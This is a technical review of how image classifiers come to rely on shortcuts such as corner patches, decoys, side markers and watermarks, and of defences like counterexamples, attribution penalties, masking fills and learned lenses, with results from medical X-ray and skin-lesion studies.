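Two results suggest that the higher accuracy with a random shortcut was not due to the network becoming better at recognising garments. On the dataset without a shortcut, none of the defences improved accuracy notably, so training on isolated garments does not seem to improve recognition in general. Several of the gains with random shortcuts also came with unchanged or lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, especially when the shortcut agreed strongly with the class.

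A short calculation shows why the second result matters. Let A be the accuracy on images whose patch agrees with the garment, and B the accuracy on the rest. With 95% agreement in training,

ordinary accuracy = 0.95A + 0.05B

random-shortcut accuracy = 0.10A + 0.90B

A defence might raise random-shortcut accuracy from 60% to 65% and lower ordinary accuracy from 95% to 94%. Solving the two equations before and after the change shows that B rises from 55.9% to 61.6% and A falls from 97.1% to 95.7%. Better recognition of garments would raise both, but we would expect A to fall and B to rise if the network made less use of the patch.

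Dembinsky and colleagues also measured accuracy on images showing only the core feature (the garment) or only the shortcut (the patch). Without a defence, the ResNet was more accurate on the patch alone than on the garment alone at all three levels of agreement. Of the four terms, sufficiency most reliably shifted this balance towards the garment.

The core-only half of this test favours Sufficiency, because its edited training copies have the same plain background as the core-only test images. The shortcut-only half is more convincing, but a network could still pass it by learning to ignore the corner only when the background is plain. Swapping the patch in otherwise unchanged pictures would reveal this, but the study does not include a swap.

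The way λ was chosen probably makes all the gains look slightly too large. For each defence and dataset, the main results use whichever of five λ settings gave the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test set. This favours settings that scored well by chance, which matters most for gains as small as 1.6 points.

Even so, Sufficiency worked better than the log-odds model of the cat-and-dog example would predict. In that model, zeroing the patch in some of the images doesn't change its weight. The model assumes unlimited data and complete training, whereas these networks had 20,000 images and stopped training early, which may have limited their reliance on the patch. The vision transformer's results changed in the same direction as the ResNet's, though it started out more accurate and had less room to improve.

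### Why the maps changed so little

Sufficiency changed the network's behaviour more than the attribution penalties did, but it increased the garment's attribution mass only modestly, partly because its loss does not include the attribution map. Attribution mass is also insensitive to a small patch, because it only separates the garment from the rest of the picture.

For example, an attribution map might place 40% of its mass on the garment, 10% on the patch and 50% on the rest of the background. If the network stopped using the patch entirely and the other scores kept their proportions, the garment's share would rise by only 4.4 points, to 40/90, or 44.4%.

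The attribution penalties have the opposite weakness. Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks with gradient maps and evaluated them with six kinds of map. The penalties improved the three gradient-based kinds most, and had weaker and less consistent effects on occlusion maps and on LIME and SHAP, two methods that hide different parts of an image and fit a simple model to the network's outputs. If the network had fully switched to the garment, these other maps should have improved as well. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it.

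They also tested fidelity, which is how well a map ranks pixels by their effect on the network's answer. A faithful map of a network that uses the patch should highlight the patch. The test blanks pixels in steps of 5%, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up. After step i, Mᵢ is 1 if the answer has survived the loss of the highest-scored pixels and 0 if it has changed. Lᵢ is the same for the lowest-scored pixels. The fidelity score is

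Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where n is the number of steps and the cubic factor gives early steps more weight. A good map gets a high score, because the answer changes quickly in the first run and slowly in the second.

Fidelity often fell when behaviour improved. When backgrounds agreed with the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency raised random-shortcut accuracy and shifted the balance towards the garment, but the fidelity score fell for all six kinds of map. The same happened with the patch at 95% agreement when the researchers combined all four extra terms, even though the maps highlighted the garment more. They explain the second case by suggesting that the maps shifted further towards the garment than the network's behaviour did.

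Another possible cause is that a patch is more compact than a garment. If a network uses only the patch and the map ranks the patch first, blanking the top 5% of pixels changes the network's answer immediately, while blanking from the bottom leaves it unchanged almost to the end. With 20 steps, the score is 5.51, practically the maximum. If a network instead uses the garment and can still recognise it without the most important 10% of pixels, the first two steps add nothing, and the score drops to 3.65 even if the map ranks every pixel correctly. A lower fidelity score may therefore reflect evidence spread over more pixels.

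Sufficiency also exposes networks to areas of mean colour. The main fidelity test blanks out areas with the same colour, so the blanking may affect these networks less. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Dembinsky and colleagues repeated the test with Gaussian noise and reached similar conclusions.

### Decoy MNIST and randomised corners

Research on this question often uses Decoy MNIST, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Each image of a handwritten digit has a 4 by 4 grey square, the decoy, in a random corner. The digit determines the square's shade in the training images, but the shade is random in the test images.

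*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses a variant with a square in each corner. The squares have a shade of 255 − 25y for the digit y, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9. They lowered test accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. The shade always matches the digit during training, so the training data has no exceptions like the 500 wrongly coloured patches in the cat-and-dog example.

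Ross and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves the images alone and penalises the network's gradients at pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant:

penalty = Σₙ Σ_d (M_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

M_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is marked and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The penalty is small when slight changes to the marked pixels have little effect on the predictions.

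In 2019, Teso and Kersting suggested a different use for the marks. For each marked image, the engineer adds a corrected copy, called a counterexample, with the same label. In the copy, the engineer replaces the marked pixels with random values, a fixed alternative value or the values from another training image of the same class. The last option would not work for Decoy MNIST, because images of the same digit have squares of the same shade.

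Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared counterexamples with five defences that change the loss, using Decoy MNIST and a version of Fashion-MNIST with the same kind of squares. To make the counterexamples, they filled the marked pixels with random values. They also kept the original images, so half the enlarged training set had targeted noise and half had intact decoys.

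To measure attribution, they calculated a wrong-reason score, the share of the decoy's pixels that score above a threshold. They suggest setting the threshold at the average pixel score over all test maps. If 4 of a decoy's 16 pixels exceed it, the wrong-reason score is 25%, however high their scores are. The table gives averages over five training runs, with wrong-reason scores for three kinds of map.

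| Training | Digits: accuracy | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Garments: accuracy | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys in the data | 98.8% | – | – | – | 89.1% | – | – | – |
| Plain | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% | 87.7% | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
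| Grad-CAM penalty (RRR-G) | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| Influence-function penalty (RBR) | 99.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% | 87.6% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty (CDEP) | 97.1% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 76.7% | 15.9% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Reward for the object (HINT) | 96.6% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Counterexamples restored almost all the accuracy lost to the decoys and lowered all six wrong-reason scores. The gradient penalty reduced the gradient score to zero, as its loss is designed to do. On Grad-CAM and LIME maps, which neither defence used in training, the counterexamples' targeted noise did nearly as well as the penalty, scoring only 0.2 to 4.8 points worse.

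The accuracies also allow a rough estimate of how often the decoy determined the answer. Assume that a network follows the decoy in a share r of the test images and otherwise does as well as a network trained without decoys, whose accuracy is a. A random shade gives the right answer one time in ten, so

r = (a − accuracy) / (a − 0.1)

For garments, r is 39% with plain training and 2% with counterexamples. For digits, it falls from 22% to about zero. These estimates assume that the defence doesn't change how well the network recognises the object. They also count only changed answers, not changes in confidence.

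Targeted noise in half the images did not fail completely here, although it can in the log-odds model. A likely reason is that the object is almost perfectly reliable in training. Without decoys, the networks reached 99.8% training accuracy on digits and 98.7% on garments. The data are therefore closer to the max-margin case, in which a few masked images are enough.

### How complete does the mask have to be?

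Friedrich and colleagues also varied the quality of the marks, in one test randomising only half of each decoy square. These counterexamples raised accuracy by 6.7 points on digits and 3.4 on garments, compared with 20.0 and 29.4 for counterexamples with the whole square randomised. The remaining pixels still showed the shade, so the corrected copies still contained the shortcut. Random-position cutout has the same problem whenever its square covers only part of a corner patch.

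The gradient penalty was much more effective against half-marked decoys, with gains of 19.6 and 24.2 points. An engineer unsure of the mark's exact edges should therefore make the mask slightly too large, as long as it does not cover the object.

Another test randomised a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from the decoy and the object. The average accuracy of the counterexample networks rose by 0.3 points on digits and fell by 1.2 on garments, well within the variation between runs. The benefit of the original counterexamples therefore came from masking the decoy, not from extra images or noise in general. The contextual-decomposition penalty, however, raised accuracy on digits by 17.8 points even when the marks were in the wrong place, so its success with correct marks is not evidence that the marks guided it.

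Counterexamples needed many more marked images than the gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen. These networks trained for 50 passes through the data, far short of the very long training to which the max-margin result applies. Training on digits was faster with counterexamples, taking 178 seconds compared with 492 for the gradient penalty and 96 for plain training. The comparison slightly favours the loss-based methods, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its test accuracy, while counterexamples have no such setting.

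In a further experiment, the researchers trained a network on decoys for 50 passes before adding the counterexamples. Its test accuracy recovered, which suggests that targeted noise can correct an existing network as well as prevent the problem in a new one. The researchers measured only accuracy, so the experiment does not show how much the network still responded to the decoys.

### When maps and accuracy disagree

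HINT, the reward-based method in the table, encourages attribution on the object instead of penalising it on the decoy. On digits, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, but the Grad-CAM wrong-reason score also rose, from 38.7% to 46.8%. On garments, the Grad-CAM score fell from 34.8% to 27.8%, but accuracy did not improve. Judging HINT by its Grad-CAM scores alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about accuracy on both datasets.

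The disagreement was just as clear on real photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection, where some benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them. Friedrich and colleagues built two test sets with the same malignant images, but with patches in the benign images of only one set. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion should do better on the set with patches.

| Training | Accuracy, patches | Accuracy, no patches | Gap | Gradient score | Grad-CAM score |
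|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.0% | 88.4% | 4.6 | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Counterexamples | 92.6% | 87.5% | 5.1 | 32.7% | 36.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 94.2% | 88.1% | 6.1 | 16.6% | 27.4% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 92.3% | 88.4% | 3.9 | 11.9% | 0.9% |

The Grad-CAM penalty almost removed the patch from the Grad-CAM maps but narrowed the accuracy gap by only 0.7 points. The gradient penalty halved the gradient score, yet the gap widened. Counterexamples did not change the maps or the gap much. The benign images in the two sets may also differ in other ways, so the gap is not a pure measure of reliance on patches.

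Friedrich and colleagues take the lower wrong-reason scores as a sign that the methods work even where accuracy does not improve. The persistent gap makes this hard to accept, and they acknowledge that the networks still use the patches to some extent. They also state that the wrong-reason score fell for every method on every dataset, but several scores in their results rose, including two of HINT's and the Grad-CAM score for counterexamples on skin images.

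The skin images may contain other shortcuts. After the researchers penalised attribution on the coloured patches, they noticed the dark corners of some photographs when looking at the maps. A network can still use one shortcut when another is suppressed, which would help explain why accuracy did not improve.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about saliency maps in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They studied training methods that use masks to move attribution towards features an expert had labelled as important. These methods improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but the improvement was not closely related to how well they had corrected the attribution.

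Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A tint or a change in contrast, for instance, affects every pixel, including those of the object. This argument applies less to a corner patch, which is confined to one area. But their result shows that the masks can help for reasons other than the corrected maps, so better accuracy does not prove that the correction worked as intended.

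*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) uses a harder variant of Decoy MNIST to measure reliance on the decoy, a coloured area beside the digit. The digit and decoy swap places at random. The study compares a gradient penalty with two defences that train the network to withstand changes to the decoy. One searches for the most damaging changes, and the other calculates a limit on the effect of any allowed change. Noise replacement is similar to both but weaker, because it uses random changes instead of the worst ones.

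Each defence alone did better than plain training, and combining the gradient penalty with either of the others did far better still. To see what the networks used, the study compared their sensitivity to the decoy with their sensitivity to the digit:

ratio = ‖m × ∂f/∂x‖ / ‖(1 − m) × ∂f/∂x‖

where f is the output and the mask m is 1 on the decoy and 0 elsewhere. The defence based on a calculated limit increased the digit's contribution but did not fully suppress the decoy's. This is a measured example of a network that improved while still responding to the shortcut, though gradients capture only its response to small changes.

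### Editing a copyright tag

A mark can also be made uninformative without hiding it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) pasted a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of CelebA portraits. The task was to recognise smiling people, and the tag's opacity was correlated with smiling.

The method uses a generative model to make a small, realistic edit that changes the network's answer. A teacher, which can be a person or another network, then checks the edit. If the edit changed the smile, the new image gets the new label. If it changed only the tag, the image keeps its original label and joins the training set. The second case resembles swapping, because the network trains on the same face and label with the other version of the tag.

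With 1,000 training images and a strong correlation, average accuracy over the four combinations of smile and tag rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. The best competing method reached 68.7%, and augmenting the images with a generative model but no teacher gave 63.1%. The teacher in this experiment was a network trained on data without the artificial correlation. This is a considerable advantage, although the competing methods also had perfect information about the groups.

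The edits also test what the network relies on. Before the correction, the edits that changed the network's answer altered the tag, while afterwards they altered the facial expression. However, Bender and colleagues show only individual examples and do not count how often each kind of edit occurred. Their method also does not mask anything, so it supports replacing a corner mark with another version of itself, not blanking it or filling it with noise.

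### What augmentation does to attribution maps

A change in attribution maps after training with cutout would be hard to interpret if augmentation makes the maps less reliable. Won, Bae and Kim (2023) studied this problem in *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* for methods that combine images, including mixup and CutMix. They mention cutout as a forerunner of CutMix but do not test it.

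For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all five augmentations tested raised accuracy, from 76.3% to between 77.4% and 79.2%. They also lowered the average attribution mass inside a box around the object, from 55.9% to between 47.6% and 53.0%. The attribution maps from the augmented networks often covered more of the object, but they spread even further into the background.

To compare fidelity between networks, Won and colleagues first blanked each image from its lowest-scored squares upwards and recorded how long the network's score for the class held up. This test has a flaw when the networks differ. A network that tolerates missing pixels does well even with a poor map. They therefore blanked the squares in random order as well and subtracted the second result from the first:

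fidelity = area under the curve for lowest-scored first − area under the curve for random order

On ImageNet, the uncorrected scores correlated at 0.87 with tolerance for random blanking. After the subtraction, the correlation was −0.19. The same correction would be useful in comparing any networks trained with and without cutout.

On the corrected measure, the ordinary network scored 52.1 on ImageNet and the CutMix network scored 46.2. Another augmented network, trained with a method that pastes in images repeatedly, scored 52.6, not significantly different from the ordinary network's score. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network scored 27.5 and the five augmented networks scored between 12.2 and 24.3.

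The researchers then tested the two halves of mixup separately. Blending only the images lowered the ImageNet score from 52.1 to 51.1, while blending only the labels lowered it to 45.7. Softening the labels without any blending also lowered the score. Some of this decline may come from how the score is calculated, because networks trained on softer labels give less confident answers, and two curves that start lower have less room to differ. But softer labels also reduced the attribution mass on the object, which does not depend on confidence in this way.

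Cutout keeps the original label, so it avoids label mixing, which seems to be the more harmful half of mixup. It could still damage the maps, since PixMix, which blends images with abstract patterns and also keeps the label, lowered the corrected score to 48.9. None of the ImageNet images had a planted shortcut, so the study did not test whether augmentation moves reliance away from one.

### Zeros against noise in the same corner

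No published study appears to fill the same corner with zeros for one group of networks and with noise for another, then report reliance for both. The nearest experiments each test one type of fill. Dembinsky and colleagues replaced the whole background with a constant colour, while Friedrich and colleagues replaced only the decoy with random values. The two experiments differ too much in their images, shortcuts and measures to show how the fills compare. Bacha and George measured both accuracy and attribution for a corner patch but did not test a defence.

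Counterexamples would be a convenient method to start with, because it allows either a fixed value or random values in the marked region. An experiment could train networks on the cat-and-dog images with each fill, masking the corner in every image in one run and in half of the images in another. It should include networks trained from scratch and networks that already rely on the patch, because in theory the difference between zeros and noise should be largest when an engineer fine-tunes an existing network on images that all have the corner masked.

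The main measure should be the change in logits when the patch's colour is swapped, because this favours neither the cutout fill nor the noise fill. Networks that no longer see patches in training need a second check, such as swapping the colour of a patch in another corner, to distinguish a remaining response to the old shortcut from a general sensitivity to coloured squares.

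## Corner marks in medical images

Ordinary hospital X-rays have corner marks too. Radiographers add a letter L or R to show which side of the body is which, and many X-rays also contain printed text, such as a note about the patient's position. The style of these marks varies between hospitals, so a network can use them to identify an image's hospital. If most of the sick patients in the training data come from one hospital, the marks also predict the diagnosis.

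### Side markers in COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, several research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier to find out what it relied on. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from publications and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, so any systematic difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. On X-rays from other hospitals, the classifier lost half of its predictive performance.

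Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the side markers too. They also highlighted arrows and annotations found only in the COVID-19 collection. To check the maps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image and measured how the network's log-odds for COVID-19 changed. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

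The marker from the positive image raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The opposite swap lowered the positive image's log-odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. According to the reported p-values, none of the 1,000 random swaps lowered the positive image's log-odds by more, and only four raised the negative image's by more.

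This is direct evidence of reliance on a real corner mark. Both images had a marker before and after the swap, so an unfamiliar blank region can't explain the change. But the numbers come from one pair of X-rays, and the p-values compare patches within those images, not patients, so the results don't show how large the effect is on average.

Masking the markers would not have removed every shortcut. The maps also highlighted the edges of the image, where patients' positions differed between the collections. When the researchers moved the shoulders and collarbones in a negative image up to the top corners, the log-odds rose by 6.57. DeGrave and colleagues did not test masking as a defence. They recommend collecting training images in the same way as the images the system will classify.

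### When a black rectangle reveals the answer

Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, trained a ResNet-34 to tell left knees from right ones, so that software could add the side marker automatically. About 98% of their 2,892 training X-rays already had a correct marker. They removed these markers because the network could otherwise have relied on the letter instead of the knee's anatomy.

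The researchers cropped each training image to an area without a marker rather than covering the markers with black rectangles. Radiographers usually place the marker for a right knee on the left side of the picture and the marker for a left knee on the right side, so the position of a rectangle would have revealed which knee was shown almost as reliably as the letter on the marker. Removing the markers without a trace was also difficult, because some were very close to the knee or even inside the tissue.

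Cropping can leave its own clue. If it removes a strip from the left side of every right-knee image, those knees end up closer to the left edge. Quinsten and colleagues considered cropping unnecessary for the validation images because the network had never learned what the markers mean. A network that relied on an off-centre knee should therefore have done worse on those images. The results section reports no errors on 932 X-rays from the same hospital and 489 from a neighbouring one. The abstract gives accuracies of 99.8% and 99.9%, which would still mean only about two errors in total.

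Occlusion maps for eight of these images mainly highlighted the fibula, the thin bone on the outer side of the lower leg. Its position is a sound anatomical basis for telling a left knee from a right one.

The problem with the rectangles can arise whenever the mask M in x' = (1 − M)x + Mδ depends on the label. A block of black or speckled pixels usually reveals M, so the edited image contains a clue to the label, whatever the fill δ is.

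Suppose that 90% of COVID-19 images and 20% of other images have text in one corner, and an engineer covers the text with a black box wherever it appears. The box marks the same images as the text did, so its presence raises the log-odds of COVID-19 by the same amount, ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50. A box filled with noise would be just as informative. Putting a box in that corner of every image reduces this increase to zero.

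The first kind of mask can also cause new errors if a hospital runs the network on unmasked images. None of these images has a box, and the absence of a box changes the log-odds of COVID-19 by ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. The network therefore divides the odds of COVID-19 by eight for every patient.

Even if every image has a box, the size of the box can reveal which hospital an image came from when each box is fitted to its text, because one hospital's labels may be longer than another's. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical question-answering benchmarks, similarly notes that masks and coloured overlays on medical images can reveal the location or category of the answer.

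The simplest remedy is to mask the same region in every image, both in training and when the model is used. Another is to choose the region at random, regardless of the label or the corner mark. The masking then gives no information about the label, but the corner mark stays visible in many images. Random cutout did little to counter the planted squares in Boland and colleagues' X-rays.

*Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025) used a uniform mask to test two networks. One identifies the body part in an X-ray, and the other identifies how a chest X-ray was taken and whether it is upright. A side marker could help with the second task, because an upside-down letter shows that the whole image is inverted. The researchers set a 48-pixel border around each test image to zero,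 so the border looks the same whatever the label.

Such a mask can hide a lot of core evidence. The networks take 256 by 256 pixel images, so a 48-pixel border leaves only 39% of the picture visible. For the knee X-rays, a uniform mask would also have had to cover tissue wherever a marker might lie.

Ordinary preprocessing can accidentally create a label-dependent mask. Mitsuyama and colleagues shrink each X-ray until its longer side measures 256 pixels, then fill the rest of the square with black. If a program turns a tall image on its side before this step, the black bars move from the sides to the top and bottom. A network could recognise the rotation from the bars without using the patient's anatomy.

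### Networks that respond to the mask

Experiments on ordinary photographs show how strongly a mask can affect a network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out more and more 16 by 16 pixel squares of ImageNet pictures and tested a ResNet-50 that had not trained on masked images. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, they had little to do with what was still visible. They changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least important squares first.

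Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. They repeated the test with three other fills: the dataset's mean colour, one random colour for each image, and a separate random colour for each pixel, which is noise replacement. The results closely matched those for black, so noise caused about as much bias as a constant colour. Blurring the squares caused less bias, but a blurred region can still reveal what it contains. The researchers could roughly recognise the objects even in completely blurred pictures.

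Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared two constant fills, mean grey and black. They covered random squares of ImageNet pictures and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all levels of masking, from none of the picture to all of it. The average was 24% with grey and 18% with black. Both studies applied these fills at test time to networks that had not been trained on them, so the comparisons do not show which fill works better as a training defence.

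Training on masked images reduces missingness bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with a random half of the squares blacked out, covering parts of a test image changed its predictions much less often. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that this training only partly solves the problem, because a network can still use the shape of the mask.

To test this, they covered the labelled object in each picture with a black or grey mask that matched its outline exactly. A mask shaped like a pair of sunglasses might still lead a network to predict "sunglasses". For comparison, they cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner of the picture. The rearranged mask hides about the same area but no longer has the object's outline.

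Moving the quarters can also uncover parts of the object, so we would expect accuracy to rise. For sunglasses and obelisks, it rose much less than it did with a masking method that hides the outline. For some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could fall, meaning the network did better when a shirt-shaped mask hid the whole shirt than when parts of it were visible.

The fill colour also affected the network's classifications. Sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey, so the filled outlines resembled the objects they hid. Black fill could also mislead the network, which often classified pictures of a prairie grouse as a black grouse after the researchers had blacked out the bird.

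Balasubramanian and Feizi then tested a ResNet-50 trained with augmentations that used grey fills. It handled grey regions far better in general, but it still seemed to use the outline for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

This result leaves open whether some form of augmentation could solve the problem. Random Erasing, one of the augmentations they discuss, uses randomly placed rectangles, so it never gives a network examples of object-shaped outlines to ignore. A stronger test would train a network on pictures with mismatched outlines, such as a cat-shaped hole in a picture of a dog.

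The two studies are compatible. Training on masked images makes masks familiar to the network, so they disrupt it less. But if a mask's shape or position predicts the label, training also teaches the network to use the mask as a clue, as would have happened with the knee rectangles.

Both studies also offer ways to avoid a visible fill. Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking hides the region at every layer of a convolutional network and fills the edges with averages of neighbouring values. It gave an average accuracy of 58% in the test where black and grey fills gave 18% and 24%. For vision transformers, Jain and colleagues left the masked squares out of the input, which greatly reduced missingness bias.

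However, leaving squares out would not fix a label-dependent mask. The remaining squares keep their position codes, so a transformer could learn to recognise which part of the picture is missing. The engineer would still have to leave out the same squares for every label.

Skin images give a medical example of an informative outline. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), networks learned to classify skin lesions hidden behind black masks. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) extended the experiment by also replacing everything around the lesion with the average training image. It edited the training images as well as the test images, so the edit was not new to the networks at test time. The table shows the AUC for each combination, where 0.5 is chance level.

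| Lesion | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Blacked out along its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Behind a black box that fits it | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Behind a box covering about 70% of the image or more | 0.711 | 0.598 |

When the lesion is black and the background is the same in every image, little remains except the lesion's outline, but the AUC is still 0.727. With a fitted box, the main clues are the box's size, proportions and position, and the AUC is 0.670. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions, so the size of the box is correlated with the diagnosis.

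Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the task. In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) used masks that preserve a lesion's shape, pointing out that doctors use shape in diagnosis. Size is also a legitimate sign, but Bissoto and colleagues note that no guidelines keep sizes comparable between photographs. A large box may therefore mean only that the camera was close.

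### Replacing corner text with a learned filter

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, developed a defence that finds small shortcuts and replaces them automatically. It puts a filter, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier. The lens changes the image I to

I' = A·R + (1 − A)·I

This is the formula for cutout and noise replacement, with A as the mask and R as the fill, but here two small networks calculate A and R separately for each image.

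The classifier learns to label images correctly while the lens learns to make it fail. The lens is also penalised for changing more than a chosen share ρ of the image, so it does best by replacing small regions that strongly predict the label. If a replacement leaves a trace that reveals the label, the classifier can learn to use it, and training then pushes the lens to remove the trace. Training can't correct a fixed black rectangle in this way.

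Müller and colleagues first trained classifiers on photographs with planted shortcuts, then tested them on clean photographs. For CIFAR-10, they added a dot whose colour or location indicated the class. They also converted ImageNet pictures of geese and pelicans to greyscale and added a logo or a text watermark.

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy without lens | Accuracy with lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 75.1% | 76.7% |
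| CIFAR-10, coloured dot | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, dot location | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans, none | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, watermark | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens restored most of the lost accuracy for the dots and the logo, but much less for the watermark, which covered the whole image. The results are averages over three runs, and the logo result is uncertain by about 9 points either way. The test images had no shortcuts, so the scores do not measure any remaining reliance on them.

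Müller and colleagues then applied the lens to chest X-rays of healthy people and patients with COVID-19 or pneumonia from the COVID-QU-Ex dataset. Many of the images have text, markers or medical equipment in the corners. Without the lens, Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted the corners, especially areas with text, but with it they highlighted more relevant areas, including the lungs. In example outputs, the lens also removed markers and text.

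This evidence consists of example maps, and the researchers did not measure how much attribution mass moved from the corners to the lungs. They also had no X-ray validation set without shortcuts, so they could not measure whether the classifier had become better at recognising disease. Viviano and colleagues found with other methods that a better-looking map does not necessarily mean better generalisation.

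The maps are harder to interpret because a map of the edited image can't highlight text that the lens has erased, even if the classifier would use that text in an unedited image. Müller and colleagues also passed unedited images to the classifier to stabilise training. The classifier could therefore have learned to use text when it is visible and the lungs when it is not, as in the earlier example with the patch hidden in half the images. A marker swap like DeGrave and colleagues' would test for this.

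Choosing ρ is also difficult. For the dot whose location indicated the class, the best value was about 2.5%, roughly the share of the picture that the dot covered. A much larger value made the lens change too much of the image and lowered accuracy. Müller and colleagues found the best value by testing on clean images, which they did not have for the X-rays. The method also assumes that shortcuts are smaller than real signs of the class, so the lens might erase a small tumour.

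### What remains without the marks

Skin photographs contain more kinds of marks than a corner mask can cover. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven in 2,594 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. Each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. They suggest that networks may combine several weak clues or use camera differences that people can't see. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites an earlier study that found a strong correlation for black frames and ruler marks, so the strength of these shortcuts may depend on the dataset.

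A network can detect a mark from small visible remnants. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network to detect each of the seven marks, with AUCs between 0.853 and 0.982. When a black box hid 90% of the pixels, the AUCs were still between 0.713 and 0.979. Coloured patches were the easiest to detect with the box in place, probably because they often extend to the edge of the picture. A mask over the middle of an image therefore does little to hide marks near the border.

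To test reliance on the marks, the researchers built "trap sets", in which the link between the marks and the diagnosis is stronger than usual in training and reversed in testing. They compared ordinary images with images that had the average background. They also tested a method that trains the network to discard information about the marks. The Atlas in the table is a separate collection of skin images without reversed marks.

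| Network | Training | AUC, trap set | AUC, Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary images | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| ResNet-18 | Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 |
| ResNet-18 | Discarding information about marks | 0.514 | 0.760 |
| Inception-v4 | Ordinary images | 0.526 | 0.785 |
| Inception-v4 | Average background | 0.558 | 0.724 |

The ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images ranked the trap images worse than chance, as we would expect if it followed the marks. Replacing the background raised its AUC by 0.177, but the gain for Inception-v4 was only 0.032, about the size of the variation between data splits. Both networks did worse on the Atlas with the average background, perhaps because the skin around a lesion contains useful information.

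Bissoto and colleagues conclude that changing the background is not enough, because hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion itself. This fits the modest AUCs. But the average background gave the ResNet-18 its best trap result, so changing the background did help against some of the marks.

In *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), all the networks classified images without marks almost perfectly, but their performance fell when the images contained rulers. It fell less for networks trained to discard information about the marks than for the baseline. Targeted masking requires someone to find the marks first, which can be difficult in practice. An automatic search by colour did not work for rulers, probably because hairs have similar pixel values, so the researchers had to label the images by hand.

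A chest X-ray's source can remain recognisable even when a corner mask is applied correctly. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from. They sampled 100,000 images from each collection, gave them the same size and file format, and kept each patient's images together in either the training or the test data. They then cropped the images tightly to the lungs and put the same two black patches in the top corners of every image.

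A ResNet-50 still identified the source with an average F1 score of 99.3%. The F1 score combines the share of a network's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The score was 99.0% when the images showed only the lungs, the heart and nearby vessels, and 88.6% when they showed only the outlines of anatomical structures. Guessing among the four equally large collections would give about 25%.

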